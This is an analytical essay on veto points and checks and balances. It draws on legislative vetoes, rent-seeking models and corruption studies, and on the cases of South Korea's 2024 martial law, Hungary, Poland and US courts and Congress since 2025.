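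The legal scholar Lani Guinier nevertheless argued in 1994 that supermajority rules could be one way to protect minorities. They can do so where a vulnerable group has enough seats, but in the 1966 vote a group needed 33 senators to keep the debate going, and no senator was Black. A general veto helps minorities that are already well represented in the legislature, while small or excluded groups must rely on others to use it for them.

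### Vetoes for named groups

Northern Ireland and Belgium solve the problem of representation by giving vetoes to particular communities. Since the peace agreement of 1998, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly have registered as unionist, nationalist or other. Thirty members can sign a "petition of concern" against a measure. The measure then needs either a majority of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of all votes and at least 40% of each community's votes. Neither community can therefore govern alone, as the unionists did before 1972.

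Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly could use a petition of concern against measures that had nothing to do with relations between unionists and nationalists. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party had enough members to sign a petition alone, and the measure failed. A power meant to protect one minority had been used against gay couples, who were another. The British Parliament legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland in 2019, and a 2022 law required petitions to have signatures from more than one party.

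A group veto also encourages people to stay in the recognised groups. Members who register as "other" do not count towards the separate unionist and nationalist thresholds, so they have less influence on contested votes. This became harder to justify in 2022, when the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community, won 17 of the 90 seats.

Belgium reserves its strongest group veto for certain important laws, including many that divide powers between its regions and language communities. In each chamber, these laws need a majority of the Dutch-speaking members and a majority of the French-speaking members, as well as two thirds of all votes. On most other bills, three quarters of a language group can use the "alarm bell" procedure if they believe that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. This only suspends the bill while the cabinet looks for a solution. Apart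 from the prime minister, the cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers.

Belgian politicians have hardly ever used the alarm bell. They may have little need for it, because a cabinet with equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers can settle disputes before a bill reaches parliament. The Belgian rules are narrower than the Northern Irish petition originally was, but they too protect only the groups they name. Belgium's small German-speaking community, for example, has no language group of its own in the federal parliament.

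Whether such vetoes are worth having depends partly on what would happen without them. Weingast argues that democracies survive only if they protect the vital interests of groups strong enough to destroy them, citing the landowners who supported Chile's military coup in 1973. On this view, vetoes are a way to keep the peace, and they go to dangerous groups more readily than to vulnerable ones. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such concessions can help a country become democratic, but they note that many democracies later removed them and remained stable. South Africa, for instance, guaranteed minority parties cabinet seats only temporarily after apartheid.

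### Vetoes tied to rights

A constitution can instead attach the veto to a list of rights, so that even one person can invoke it in court. Levitsky and Ziblatt favour this approach. They would bar ordinary majorities from overriding individual liberties, such as speech, worship and the vote, or the rules of fair political competition. They would let majorities decide everything else, so they oppose the filibuster.

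Tying the veto to rights would have made a large difference in 1966, when senators could try to stop the housing bill simply because they disliked it. Opponents would instead have had to persuade a court that the bill violated a protected liberty. They might have argued that property owners had a right to choose their tenants. In the early twentieth century, as Levitsky and Ziblatt note, the Supreme Court struck down laws on child labour, working hours and wages. A list of rights therefore limits a veto only to the extent that judges interpret those rights narrowly.

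Another way to narrow a veto is to separate it from an ordinary vote against a proposal. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe analyse a system that decides by majority but lets any member cast a veto. Under unanimity, any no vote blocks a reform, whether the voter would be harmed by it or merely doubts that it will work. With a separate veto, a doubter can vote no without blocking the reform, while a member it would harm can still stop it. In their model, this combines most of the advantages of majority rule and unanimity. But the model assumes that the group wants only reforms that make nobody worse off. A fair housing law would make a landlord who profits from discrimination worse off, so the landlord could veto it.

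Listed rights are also only as secure as the rule for amending the list. In 2008 the California Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage, and later that year 52.3% of voters approved a constitutional amendment to take it away. Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest requiring two thirds of both chambers, or the agreement of two successive parliaments, to change basic rights. A two-thirds requirement would have protected couples in California from that referendum, but it also makes an existing constitutional ban on same-sex marriage harder to repeal.

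## Do veto points slow capture by organised interests or help it?

A rule that lets minorities block changes also lets trade associations block them, since they are minorities too. Defenders of veto points answer that most lobbies want something new from the government, and that each additional body that must consent makes it more expensive to get.

Economists call the pursuit of such privileges rent-seeking. A group spends money to obtain a tariff, a subsidy or a licence that keeps out competitors, instead of producing more or better goods. In *Politicians, Legislation, and the Economy* (2014, first published in 1981), McCormick and Tollison treat the legislature as a broker that transfers wealth between groups. In a legislature with two chambers, a group needs enough votes in both.

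Suppose a sugar tariff would cost each of 20 million households $5 a year and bring 50 growers $80 million a year between them. No household will campaign over $5, but each grower stands to gain $1.6 million. Most households will never hear of the tariff, so the majority won't vote it down, which was Madison's remedy for a minority faction. If it costs $30 million to win over each body that must agree, the growers will pay for two approvals but not three.

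Extra approvals should therefore deter groups whose privilege is worth little compared with the cost of persuading another body, and groups with friends in only one chamber. They will not deter a group that expects to gain $200 million. It will spend $90 million on lobbying instead of $60 million, which wastes more money. Extra approvals also don't deter a group that only wants to keep what it has.

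The political scientist Marcus Ethridge makes this defense in *The Case for Gridlock*. According to a book review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, he argues that the framers of the US Constitution made laws hard to pass partly to frustrate rent-seeking. In his account, Progressive reformers weakened this protection by moving decisions from Congress to expert agencies. Organised groups have more influence there because the general public is unorganised and rarely takes part in an agency's work. The Cato Institute's *Of Bureaucrats and Matrimony* summarises his conclusion that the Progressives were wrong to expect better policy from bypassing a gridlocked Congress.

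But people bypass Congress partly because it is slow. Italian governments responded to a difficult parliament by relying on executive orders, and American lobbyists can turn to the states. In *Gridlock Reduces Rent-Seeking in Washington, Increases it in State Governments*, the legal scholar Josh Blackman quotes the Republican Governors Association explaining that governors' offices had become "attractive targets" because Congress was passing so little. More veto points in Congress may therefore move rent-seeking elsewhere. They also make it harder for Congress to overrule an agency that has already given a group what it wanted.

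### Privileges that are hard to repeal

An interest group will pay more for a privilege that lasts. In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, Landes and Posner (1975) point out that an industry can't sue a legislature for breaking a bargain. In 1938 Congress passed a law that protected airlines from new competitors and supported high fares, but nothing stopped the next Congress from repealing it. Second chambers, committees and filibusters make repeal less likely. They also make the original law more expensive to obtain, but Landes and Posner think they usually raise its value to the group by more than its cost.

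Suppose a tariff brings an industry 10 million a year, and the industry would need 11 million next year to give up 10 million now. If the legislature has a 50% chance of repealing the tariff each year, the tariff is worth about 18 million at the start. If a second chamber reduces that chance to 10%, the tariff is worth 55 million. Even if the second chamber doubles the cost of getting the tariff from 10 million to 20 million, the industry's profit rises from about 8 million to 35 million.

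The industry might also spend the money and then fail in the second chamber. In this example, it would still do better on average with two chambers than with one chamber and certain success, as long as its chance of winning was above about 52%. Landes and Posner's conclusion therefore depends on how much a veto point reduces the chance of repeal compared with the chance of passage, which they assume rather than measure.

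Landes and Posner make a similar argument about courts. Judges who obeyed the current legislature could stop enforcing an old bargain as soon as a rival group offered more. Independent judges who follow the intentions of the legislature that passed the law will keep enforcing it, but they may also strike it down, which reduces its value. With an interest rate of 10% and a 20% chance in each period that the courts will nullify the law, Landes and Posner calculate that a lasting law is worth 2.8 to 2.9 times as much as one that is sure to last exactly one period. This advantage would disappear only if the chance of nullification reached 45% to 50% per period.

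Congress did not deregulate air fares until 1978, forty years after it passed the airline law. But a law can survive for other reasons, such as voters' approval. Durability also makes good laws more valuable. A clean-air law is worth more to the people who campaigned for it if polluters cannot easily get it repealed. Someone therefore has to decide which laws are privileges. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, argues that we cannot use interest-group theory to decide this, because calling a group's influence excessive presupposes a view about what the law should be.

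### Why a chamber might add its own hurdles

Constitutions create only some of the veto points in a legislature. The US Constitution, for example, does not mention committee chairs or the filibuster. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, explain why a chamber might create more of its own. In their model, as Testa describes it, one lobby pays legislators to pass a bill, another pays them to block it, and legislators care only about the money.

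Suppose a lobby would spend up to 6 million to stop a bill in a chamber of 100 members. The bill needs 51 votes to pass, so the lobby must buy 50 members to block it. If the bill's sponsors pay first, they can protect it by giving all 100 members 120,000 each, or 12 million in total, because buying any 50 would then cost the lobby 6 million. If the chamber requires 60 votes, the lobby needs only 41 members, and the sponsors must spend about 14.6 million. Adding a second chamber with the same 51-vote rule raises the sponsors' spending from 12 million to 24 million, because the lobby can defeat the bill in either chamber. If a committee chair can kill the bill alone, the sponsors must pay the chair about 6 million more.

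Whether the chamber gains from such a chair depends on how many sponsors give up when the price rises. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Price of passing a bill (millions) | Bills whose sponsors pay | First chamber's income (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chamber, no powerful chair | 12 | 60 | 720 |
| One chamber with a powerful chair | 18 | 35 | 630 |
| Two chambers, no powerful chair | 24 | 20 | 240 |
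| Two chambers, powerful chair in the first | 30 | 15 | 270 |

With one chamber, the chair raises the price of a bill by half, which drives away too much business for the chamber to gain. With two chambers, the chair raises the first chamber's income per bill by half but the total price by only a quarter, so the first chamber gains. The other chamber loses income and may respond by adding hurdles of its own.

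This argument weakens the defense less than Landes and Posner's does. Lobbies in the example buy 15 laws instead of 60, as a defender of vetoes would want. But sponsors who cannot pay, such as people seeking to repeal a privilege, face the same price. The example also suggests that a hurdle may exist because it is profitable to legislators, even if they defend it as a chance for careful review. Real legislators also care about policy and re-election, so the model exaggerates how far payments explain their rules.

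A slow procedure can also make legislators easier to influence. Testa describes research by Facchini and Testa (2016) in which time is scarce and each additional veto player makes a bill less likely to pass before time runs out. This weakens legislators' bargaining position against a lobby, because they do not have time for a long dispute over its demands.

### Why a checked president may be cheaper to bribe

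Voters have sometimes chosen to remove checks on their presidents. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, explain how this could benefit a poor majority. If checks prevent a president from taking public money, the president is more tempted to accept a bribe.

Suppose a tax on the rich raises 100, which the president can split between paying the poor and keeping money personally. The president cares about the poor but also wants money, though each extra unit kept matters less than the one before. Let the president's satisfaction equal the amount the poor receive plus eight times the square root of the amount the president gets. An unchecked president maximises satisfaction by keeping 16 and paying 84 to the poor, which gives 84 + 32 = 116. The rich cannot profitably bribe this president, because any deal that gave a satisfaction of 116 would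 cost them at least the 100 they already pay.

Now suppose that a legislature stops the president from keeping anything. The poor receive the whole 100, and the president's satisfaction is 100. The rich can offer the president a bribe of 16 to cut the payment to the poor to 68. The president's satisfaction would still be 100, with 68 from the payment to the poor and 32 from the bribe, so a slightly larger bribe would be enough to persuade the president to make the cut.

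| Situation | Poor receive | President gets | Rich pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Checks, no bribe | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks, bribe | 68 | 16 | 84 |

The poor are better off with checks if the rich arrange a bribe less than half the time. If bribery is more likely than that, the poor are better off letting the president take 16.

If the rich could arrange a bribe 80% of the time but honest judges would prevent half of these deals, the chance of bribery would fall to 40% and the poor would prefer checks again. Even a corruptible judge can help. If the rich must bribe both the president and a judge with the same preferences, the cheapest deal gives the two officials 4 each and leaves the poor with 84, no less than they would get without checks. The model therefore supports the original defense when an additional veto player can stop the corrupt deal itself,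 whereas the legislature in the example could only stop the president from taking public money.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply their theory to Latin America. Constitutions that strengthened the president won 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. Each country's president had campaigned against a wealthy elite that, in his account, controlled politics. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, told its congress that his government was "not for sale". But the economists acknowledge that the presidents never argued that checks make politicians cheaper to buy.

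They also analysed a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, which asked whether a president could ever have sufficient grounds to close the congress. A quarter of respondents said yes. Five of the countries had removed congressional checks on the president since the late 1980s. In those five, the gap in yes answers between people who most favoured government action against inequality and people who most opposed it was 11.9 percentage points wider than elsewhere. The gap between the poorer four fifths of the population and the richest fifth was 6.3 points wider.

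These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Poorer voters may have supported closing congress because it was obstructing a president who had promised them money, whether or not anyone was bribing politicians.

### How often lobbyists get what they want

The largest body of evidence on American lobbying comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues. They randomly selected 98 issues involving interest groups and followed them from 1999 to 2002. The Cato Institute's review reports that they identified 2,221 advocates and 214 sides, each made up of people or organisations with the same goal. On most issues little changed. Groups defending existing policy usually had an easy time and often did not need to mobilise. Campaign contributions and lobbying spending had little relation to who won.

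This seems to support Ethridge, since even rich lobbies rarely got new laws, but it doesn't show how much veto points contributed. Baumgartner and colleagues also attribute the lack of change to policymakers' limited attention and fear of uncertain results, and they did not compare the results with those of a country that has fewer vetoes. The weak relation between money and victory doesn't show that money is harmless, either. If rich groups had already obtained favourable laws, they would often be defending the status quo and could win without spending much. The study also found that the concerns of poor people rarely reached Congress's agenda, so they do not appear among the defeats.

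Change was often large when it came. After years of little change, the Environmental Protection Agency under President Clinton cut the permitted sulphur content of gasoline by 90%, and the cost of new equipment bankrupted many small refineries in the West. Such cases give businesses a reason to keep paying lobbyists through years of gridlock, so a system that rarely changes its laws does not necessarily reduce spending on lobbying.

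### Vetoes and corruption

Corruption is only part of capture, but it is easier to compare across governments than lawful lobbying. In *Political and Judicial Checks on Corruption*, Alt and Lassen (2005) studied 45 American states using a survey from 1998 and 1999 that asked reporters covering state government to rate its corruption from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.5. Alt and Lassen reasoned that a governor and legislature from the same party may not check each other, whatever the constitution provides. After allowing for income, education, urban population, tax revenue and Scandinavian ancestry (a rough measure of civic trust), they found that states with divided government throughout the preceding decade were rated about 0.7 to 0.9 points less corrupt than states that never had it.

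They also compared states that elect their supreme court judges with states that appoint them, since elected judges answer to voters and may depend less on the governor. If divided government includes cases where a governor faces a split legislature, their estimates imply that corruption is about 1.5 points lower under divided government where judges are appointed, but only 0.2 points lower where they are elected. Elected judges are associated with lower corruption mainly when one party controls the rest of the government. A second check therefore seems to add little where another already works. Tsebelis's absorption rule would suggest a similar result, though here the reason is that both checks do the same job.

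Causation might also run the other way, with voters in less corrupt states being more likely to choose divided government. Alt and Lassen checked for this and found that corruption convictions in the 1980s did not predict divided government in the 1990s. But they had corruption ratings for only one period, so they could not see whether a state's corruption fell when control of its government changed.

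Evidence about second chambers is less favourable to veto points. In *Bicameralism and corruption*, Testa (2010) studied 35 democracies from 1996 to 2004 and found that a second chamber was associated with less corruption when one party controlled both chambers and the parties were far apart ideologically. The association reversed when different parties controlled the chambers. In her model, an ideological division between the chambers weakens politicians' electoral incentive to resist a lobby, and this can outweigh the higher cost of bribing two chambers.

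The usual defense of vetoes predicts nearly the opposite, since rivals in the two chambers should watch each other most closely. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Alt and Lassen, whose estimate of the benefit of divided government was slightly larger when they included states with split legislatures. The two studies use different measures of corruption, and division between a governor and a legislature may work differently from division between chambers.

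Party competition may matter more than the number of veto points. Melki and Pickering (2020) followed American states over time and found less corruption where the parties were more polarised. Nearly all states have the same formal veto points, so these cannot explain the differences in corruption. To check that corruption was not driving polarisation, Melki and Pickering used the earlier ideology of neighbouring states to predict polarisation, and the result held. They argue that polarisation makes corruption riskier for officials.

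### New privileges and old ones

If a veto point obstructs every bill equally, it slows both the creation and the repeal of privileges. Suppose each year a group without a privilege has a 10% chance of gaining one, and a group with one has a 30% chance of losing it. An additional veto point halves both chances.

| Share of groups with a privilege | Without the extra veto | With the extra veto |
|---|---|---|
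| After two years, if none had one at first | 16% | 9% |
| After two years, if all had one at first | 52% | 73% |
| In the long run | 25% | 25% |

A veto makes it harder for organised interests to gain privileges, but also makes those privileges last longer. It therefore protects a country that starts without privileges and harms one that already has many. In the long run, the two effects offset each other, so the veto doesn't change how common privileges are.

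Vetoes reduce capture permanently only if they obstruct new privileges more than repeals. If the extra veto reduced the chance of gaining a privilege to 3% and the chance of losing one to 15%, the long-run share would fall to about 17%. A court that blocks corrupt deals might have this effect. But the people who want a privilege repealed are often the scattered households that pay for it, who are less able than an industry to campaign through several stages. If the extra veto halved the chance of gaining a privilege but cut the chance of losing one to 10%, the long-run share would rise to 33%.

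Veto points can block new privileges without protecting old ones if the legislature gives each privilege an expiry date. An industry must then win over every veto player again to keep its privilege, and by Landes and Posner's reasoning it will pay less for a law that lasts only one term. But if legislators could not agree on which laws were privileges, useful laws would need renewal too. Each renewal would also give legislators another chance to ask the industry for money.

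## Do veto points stop would-be autocrats?

A lobby that fails to win over a legislature has to give up or try again, but a president who commands an army may be able to use force instead. A veto therefore needs stronger backing to stop a would-be autocrat than to stop a tariff.

A ruler who wants to jail opponents or govern by decree may need the consent of a legislature, a court and a cabinet, and any one of them can refuse. This can stop the ruler only if the ruler's party does not control all three bodies and if soldiers, police and civil servants respect a refusal. The ruler must also be unable to get around the refusal, for example by amending the constitution or declaring an emergency. The table shows how much these conditions matter if each body has a 60% chance of giving in to pressure.

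| Situation | Chance that the ruler succeeds |
|---|---|
| One body must consent | 60% |
| Three independent bodies must consent | 22% |
| Three bodies must consent, but one party controls them all | 60% |
| Three independent bodies must consent, but officials ignore half of all refusals | 61% |

In the last case, adding more bodies with a veto would never bring the ruler's chance of success below 50%, but making officials respect every refusal would immediately cut it to 22%.

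### When one party holds every branch

*The Federalist 51* relied on officeholders to defend their own branch against the others. In 2006 the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged this idea in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". According to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, they argued that the main competition in modern government is between parties. A senator's career depends on the party's voters, donors and leaders, and a president's failure hurts everyone in the party. Branches therefore tend to cooperate when one party controls them and resist each other when rival parties do.

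On this view, checks are weakest when a ruler's party has just swept the elections, which is also when an ambitious ruler can do the most damage. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) applies the argument to members of Congress who defend Congress's powers only when the president is from the other party.

One remedy is to give powers to the opposition instead of to a branch of government. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, can force it to open an inquiry. But an inquiry can't stop an abuse; it can only expose it.

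### A night of martial law in South Korea

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night televised address and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of soldiers and police to vote, as Kim reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after Yoon declared it.

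The opposition controlled the Assembly (Gong, 2025, *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*). Only 18 of the 190 members who voted to lift martial law came from Yoon's party, so the opposition had the necessary 151 votes without them. Four days after the declaration, most of his party boycotted a motion to impeach him, and it failed. A second motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, because some of his party supported it. This is much what Levinson and Pildes would expect. If Yoon's party had held a majority, the Assembly might well not have acted in time.

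The vote also depended on how the soldiers acted. Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). The Constitutional Court later found that the Assembly could act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The protection provided by half-hearted obedience would disappear if AI systems replaced the soldiers and police.

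Yoon had also tried to get round other checks. The cabinet was supposed to deliberate before any declaration of martial law, but several of the 11 members he summoned testified that he merely told them his decision. Martial law also requires a war or a comparable emergency, and prosecutors said Yoon ordered drone flights into Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext. Courts have convicted him over the flights, and on 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). He has also appealed against a life sentence for declaring martial law.

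Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the Assembly and the Constitutional Court with ending the crisis, but their roles were very different. On the night Yoon declared martial law, only a body that could decide within hours, like the Assembly, was useful. The court could take longer because impeachment had already suspended Yoon from office. It removed him unanimously in April 2025, 111 days after receiving the case, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

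### Can deadlock invite a coup?

The division of power that stopped Yoon may also have led him to act. He had faced a hostile Assembly throughout his presidency and complained that it was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. The Constitutional Court repeatedly said in its ruling that the dispute "should have been resolved politically", according to Asia Business Daily's *Awareness of Political Methods in the Constitutional Court's Ruling*.

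The political scientist Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that deadlock between a president and a legislature gives the president a motive to govern without the legislature, and that the army may step in to settle the dispute. Both branches can claim to speak for the voters, and neither can normally dismiss the other before its term ends, so the deadlock may last for years. In a parliamentary system, a government that loses its majority falls and another replaces it.

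José Antonio Cheibub replied in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), which covers 1946 to 2002. He agreed that presidential democracies had collapsed more often, but attributed this to their history. They were more likely to follow military dictatorships, and democracies that do so are fragile whether a president or a prime minister leads them. He also found no sign that democracy was more likely to collapse when the president's party lacked a legislative majority.

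South Korea had military-backed rulers until 1987, so Cheibub would expect it to be at risk. Several of its earlier elected presidents also faced opposition majorities but did not send in troops. Deadlock may have given Yoon a motive, but it is common and rarely leads to a coup.

### How Hungary's checks changed sides

Amending Hungary's constitution takes two thirds of parliament, but the electoral system gives the winner so many extra seats that one party can reach that share with little more than half of the vote. The supermajority rule therefore doesn't always force rival parties to agree. The 2010 figures in the table come from The European Conservative, a magazine, and the later ones from Sadurski (2026), *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*.

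| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52% | 68% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% |

If seats had matched votes, each winner would have needed partners with another 13% to 15% of the seats to change the constitution.

Viktor Orbán did not have to defy any veto after 2010. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, which also elects the president and the judges of the Constitutional Court. His party, Fidesz, wrote a new constitution and electoral law, reduced the court's powers, and put its supporters in key offices.

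The two-thirds rule then protected what Fidesz had put in place. The party greatly extended the list of subjects governed by "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority of parliament can change. The list came to include public finances and sales of farmland, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026). A later government with 55% of the seats could not have changed these policies.

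Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, describes the officials whom Fidesz left in office. Many had terms of six, nine or twelve years, while parliament is elected for four. Only five of the fifteen constitutional judges were due to leave before the next election. Two of the Fiscal Council's three members could veto the budget, and if parliament had not passed a budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve it and call an election. The council members' terms ran until 2029, 2031 and 2034.

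Scheppele points out that none of these officials had resisted Fidesz while it governed. In Tsebelis's terms, Fidesz absorbed them because they shared its goals, and they became effective veto players only when their opponents won.

In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority of its own in Hungary. Scheppele, writing before the summer, expected President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to stall Magyar's most important reforms. In June Sulyok asked for help from the court and from the Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutions, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). But Fidesz had barred the court in 2013 from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment ending Sulyok's term, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional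 amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). Sulyok signed it. Magyar said that "the final obstacle" had gone, while Orbán said that tyranny was now "a reality", according to the German broadcaster DW.

The same amendment imposed an age limit that removed four constitutional judges, including the court's president. It also abolished the Fiscal Council's veto and returned several subjects to ordinary majority rule. But according to OSW, it restored the Constitutional Court's full power to review budget and tax laws, which Fidesz had restricted in 2010.

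Commentators dispute whether this rescued Hungarian democracy or was a second seizure of its institutions. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative research organisation, argues that an election lets voters replace a government but does not entitle the winner to hollow out protective institutions. OSW reports that critics also fear future majorities will treat the removal of a president as a precedent. Magyar answered that he had a "clear, huge two-thirds mandate" to dismantle the system. Orbán had claimed a comparable mandate in 2010. In *Aziz Huq responds*, a reply to the political scientist Lisa Miller's critique of checks and balances, Huq finds the same contrast between checks and the popular will in Donald Trump's movement.

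The critics have a point about the method, since a majority could use the same procedure to destroy checks as to restore them. But if Magyar had respected every veto, officials chosen by the losing party could have brought down his government over its first budget. The better test is whether he makes it harder for anyone, including Tisza, to do this again. Tisza says it wants a more proportional electoral system so that no single party can easily win a constitutional majority, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026).

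The plans for a new constitution are less reassuring. In December 2026 the government proposed a 40-member preparatory body that would include the opposition, universities and civil organisations. According to Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026), the body would have no power to decide, and the government would write the final text. The opposition would therefore be consulted but could not veto the text. Citizens can send in proposals until 15 January (*Alkotmányozás*, ma.hu, 2026).

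### Poland without a two-thirds majority

Poland's experience suggests what might have happened in Hungary if Tisza had won 60% of the seats. The Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023 without ever having the votes to amend the constitution. It still took control of the public media, the prosecution service and much of the judiciary, mostly through ordinary laws. In July 2017 President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed two bills on the courts after large protests, but he signed revised versions that December.

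A coalition under Donald Tusk won the 2023 election promising to repair the courts. It had a majority in parliament, but not the three fifths needed to override a presidential veto. An ally of Law and Justice still holds the presidency, and the party's appointees on the Constitutional Tribunal can block reforms that bypass the president. Scheppele writes that the coalition has made only modest gains in three years. The veto that delayed the capture of the courts by five months has since helped to delay their repair for years.

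Defenders of the veto can answer that Polish voters chose the president too. In 2025 voters narrowly elected another Law and Justice ally, knowing he could obstruct the government. A recently elected president has a better claim to resist than a Hungarian official appointed for twelve years by a party that has since been defeated.

The European Union was a check on both Orbán and Law and Justice, and neither could fill its institutions with supporters. It began withholding money from Hungary in December 2022, and in 2026 it agreed to release 16.4 billion euros in return for reforms. But the EU's own veto points protected the two governments. Suspending a member state's voting rights requires a unanimous finding by the other governments, and Poland and Hungary each promised to block one against the other.

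Repairing a democracy slowly may be dangerous. Scheppele cites a study of 102 attempts to reverse a slide into autocracy between 1900 and 2023, in which nearly 70% of the countries became democracies. But she also cites research finding that, over the last thirty years, 90% of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture had another autocratic episode within five years. These figures don't show how often vetoes caused the relapse, and some countries may have relapsed because the defeated leader was still popular.

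### American courts and Congress since 2025

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, which made Trump's second term a good test of Levinson and Pildes's argument. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that Trump declared to impose tariffs on Canada. House leaders then used a procedural rule to prevent a House vote for the rest of the year.

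Even if the House had agreed, Trump could have vetoed the resolution. In South Korea, a simple majority of the Assembly can end martial law without the president's consent. Veto points restrain a ruler who needs permission to do something new, but once a president has emergency powers, the same veto points can stop Congress from ending them, because the powers continue if nobody can agree.

Members of the president's party did sometimes refuse him. Republican senators, for example, kept the filibuster despite his demands to abolish it. Levinson and Pildes's theory does not easily explain their refusal, unless those senators expected to need the filibuster themselves once Democrats held the Senate.

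The courts stopped more of Trump's actions than Congress did. In *Trump v. Illinois*, in December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued, and a week later he announced that he was withdrawing it from three cities. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, the court ruled six to three that an emergency powers law did not authorise his tariffs, with two of his three appointees in the majority. But some of the tariffs had been in force for about a year by then, and on the day of the ruling he announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law.

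In other cases the Supreme Court removed obstacles for Trump. Its ruling in *Trump v. CASA*, in June 2025, limited judges' power to block a policy for people who had not sued. The Court also let Trump remove members of independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. Scheppele thinks Trump's many executive orders are partly a way to produce lawsuits through which a sympathetic court can change the constitution. Schliesser (2025), in *No (Despotic) Kings, but maybe Constitutional Monarchy?*, sees a flaw in the constitution's original design, because an energetic president can overpower the other branches.

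The tariff and National Guard cases are evidence against the view that the courts simply obey the president. They also show the weakness of a check that comes after the president has acted. A bill has no effect until it has passed every veto point, but an executive order takes effect at once unless a judge suspends it.

Courts can also fail to act before the next election. In the United States, procedural disputes and a Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity delayed Trump's trial on charges of trying to overturn his election defeat until he had won the presidency again. In Brazil, by contrast, independent police, prosecutors and the supreme court secured a 27-year sentence for former president Jair Bolsonaro for trying to overturn his own defeat, though Congress has since cut the sentence to two years.

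### When populist leaders succeed

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often democracies fall. In *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, Weyland examined forty populist governments in Latin America and Europe from 1985 to 2020 and found that seven led to authoritarian rule.

Weyland (2024), in *How Institutional Constraints and Conjunctural Opportunities Condition Populism's Threat to Democracy*, argues that a populist leader can destroy democracy only when the country's institutions are weak in some way and the leader has an unusual chance to win overwhelming support. Weyland's *Populism's Threat to Democracy* traces that chance to either an acute crisis that the leader can solve or an extraordinary windfall. Hugo Chávez had a windfall in Venezuela's oil revenue. Alberto Fujimori, elected president of Peru in 1990, ended hyperinflation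 and suppressed a guerrilla insurgency. According to UT Austin's *How Populism Dies*, he had 80% to 85% approval when he closed Congress and the courts.

Fujimori and Yoon each faced a hostile legislature and sent troops against it. Fujimori was very popular and the army obeyed him, but only about a fifth of South Koreans approved of Yoon, and his soldiers hesitated. Soldiers seem to give much more weight to a legislature's refusal when the public supports the legislature.

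If Weyland is right, sound institutions are enough to protect a democracy even from a popular leader, which would strongly support veto points. But his evidence does not quite establish this. Seven cases are few, and it is easier to recognise an institution as weak after it has failed. Some of the other 33 governments may never have had a crisis or a windfall to exploit, so checks did not necessarily save all of them. Weyland's article on the United States concluded that observers had overestimated the danger from Trump, but it dates from Trump's first term, and Scheppele considers the second far more serious.

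### Is the fear of tyranny overdone?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Tyrannophobia* (2009) that Americans' fear of dictatorship is irrational and obstructs reforms that the country needs. They say that dictatorship has never existed in the United States or even been likely, and that there are better explanations for this than the public's fear of it. In their book *The Executive Unbound*, they went on to claim that Americans live "in an age after the separation of powers", as Healy (2011) quotes them in *Hail to the Tyrant*. They regarded public opinion as almost the only remaining restraint on presidents, according to The Nation's *Eric Posner's Democracy for the Few*.

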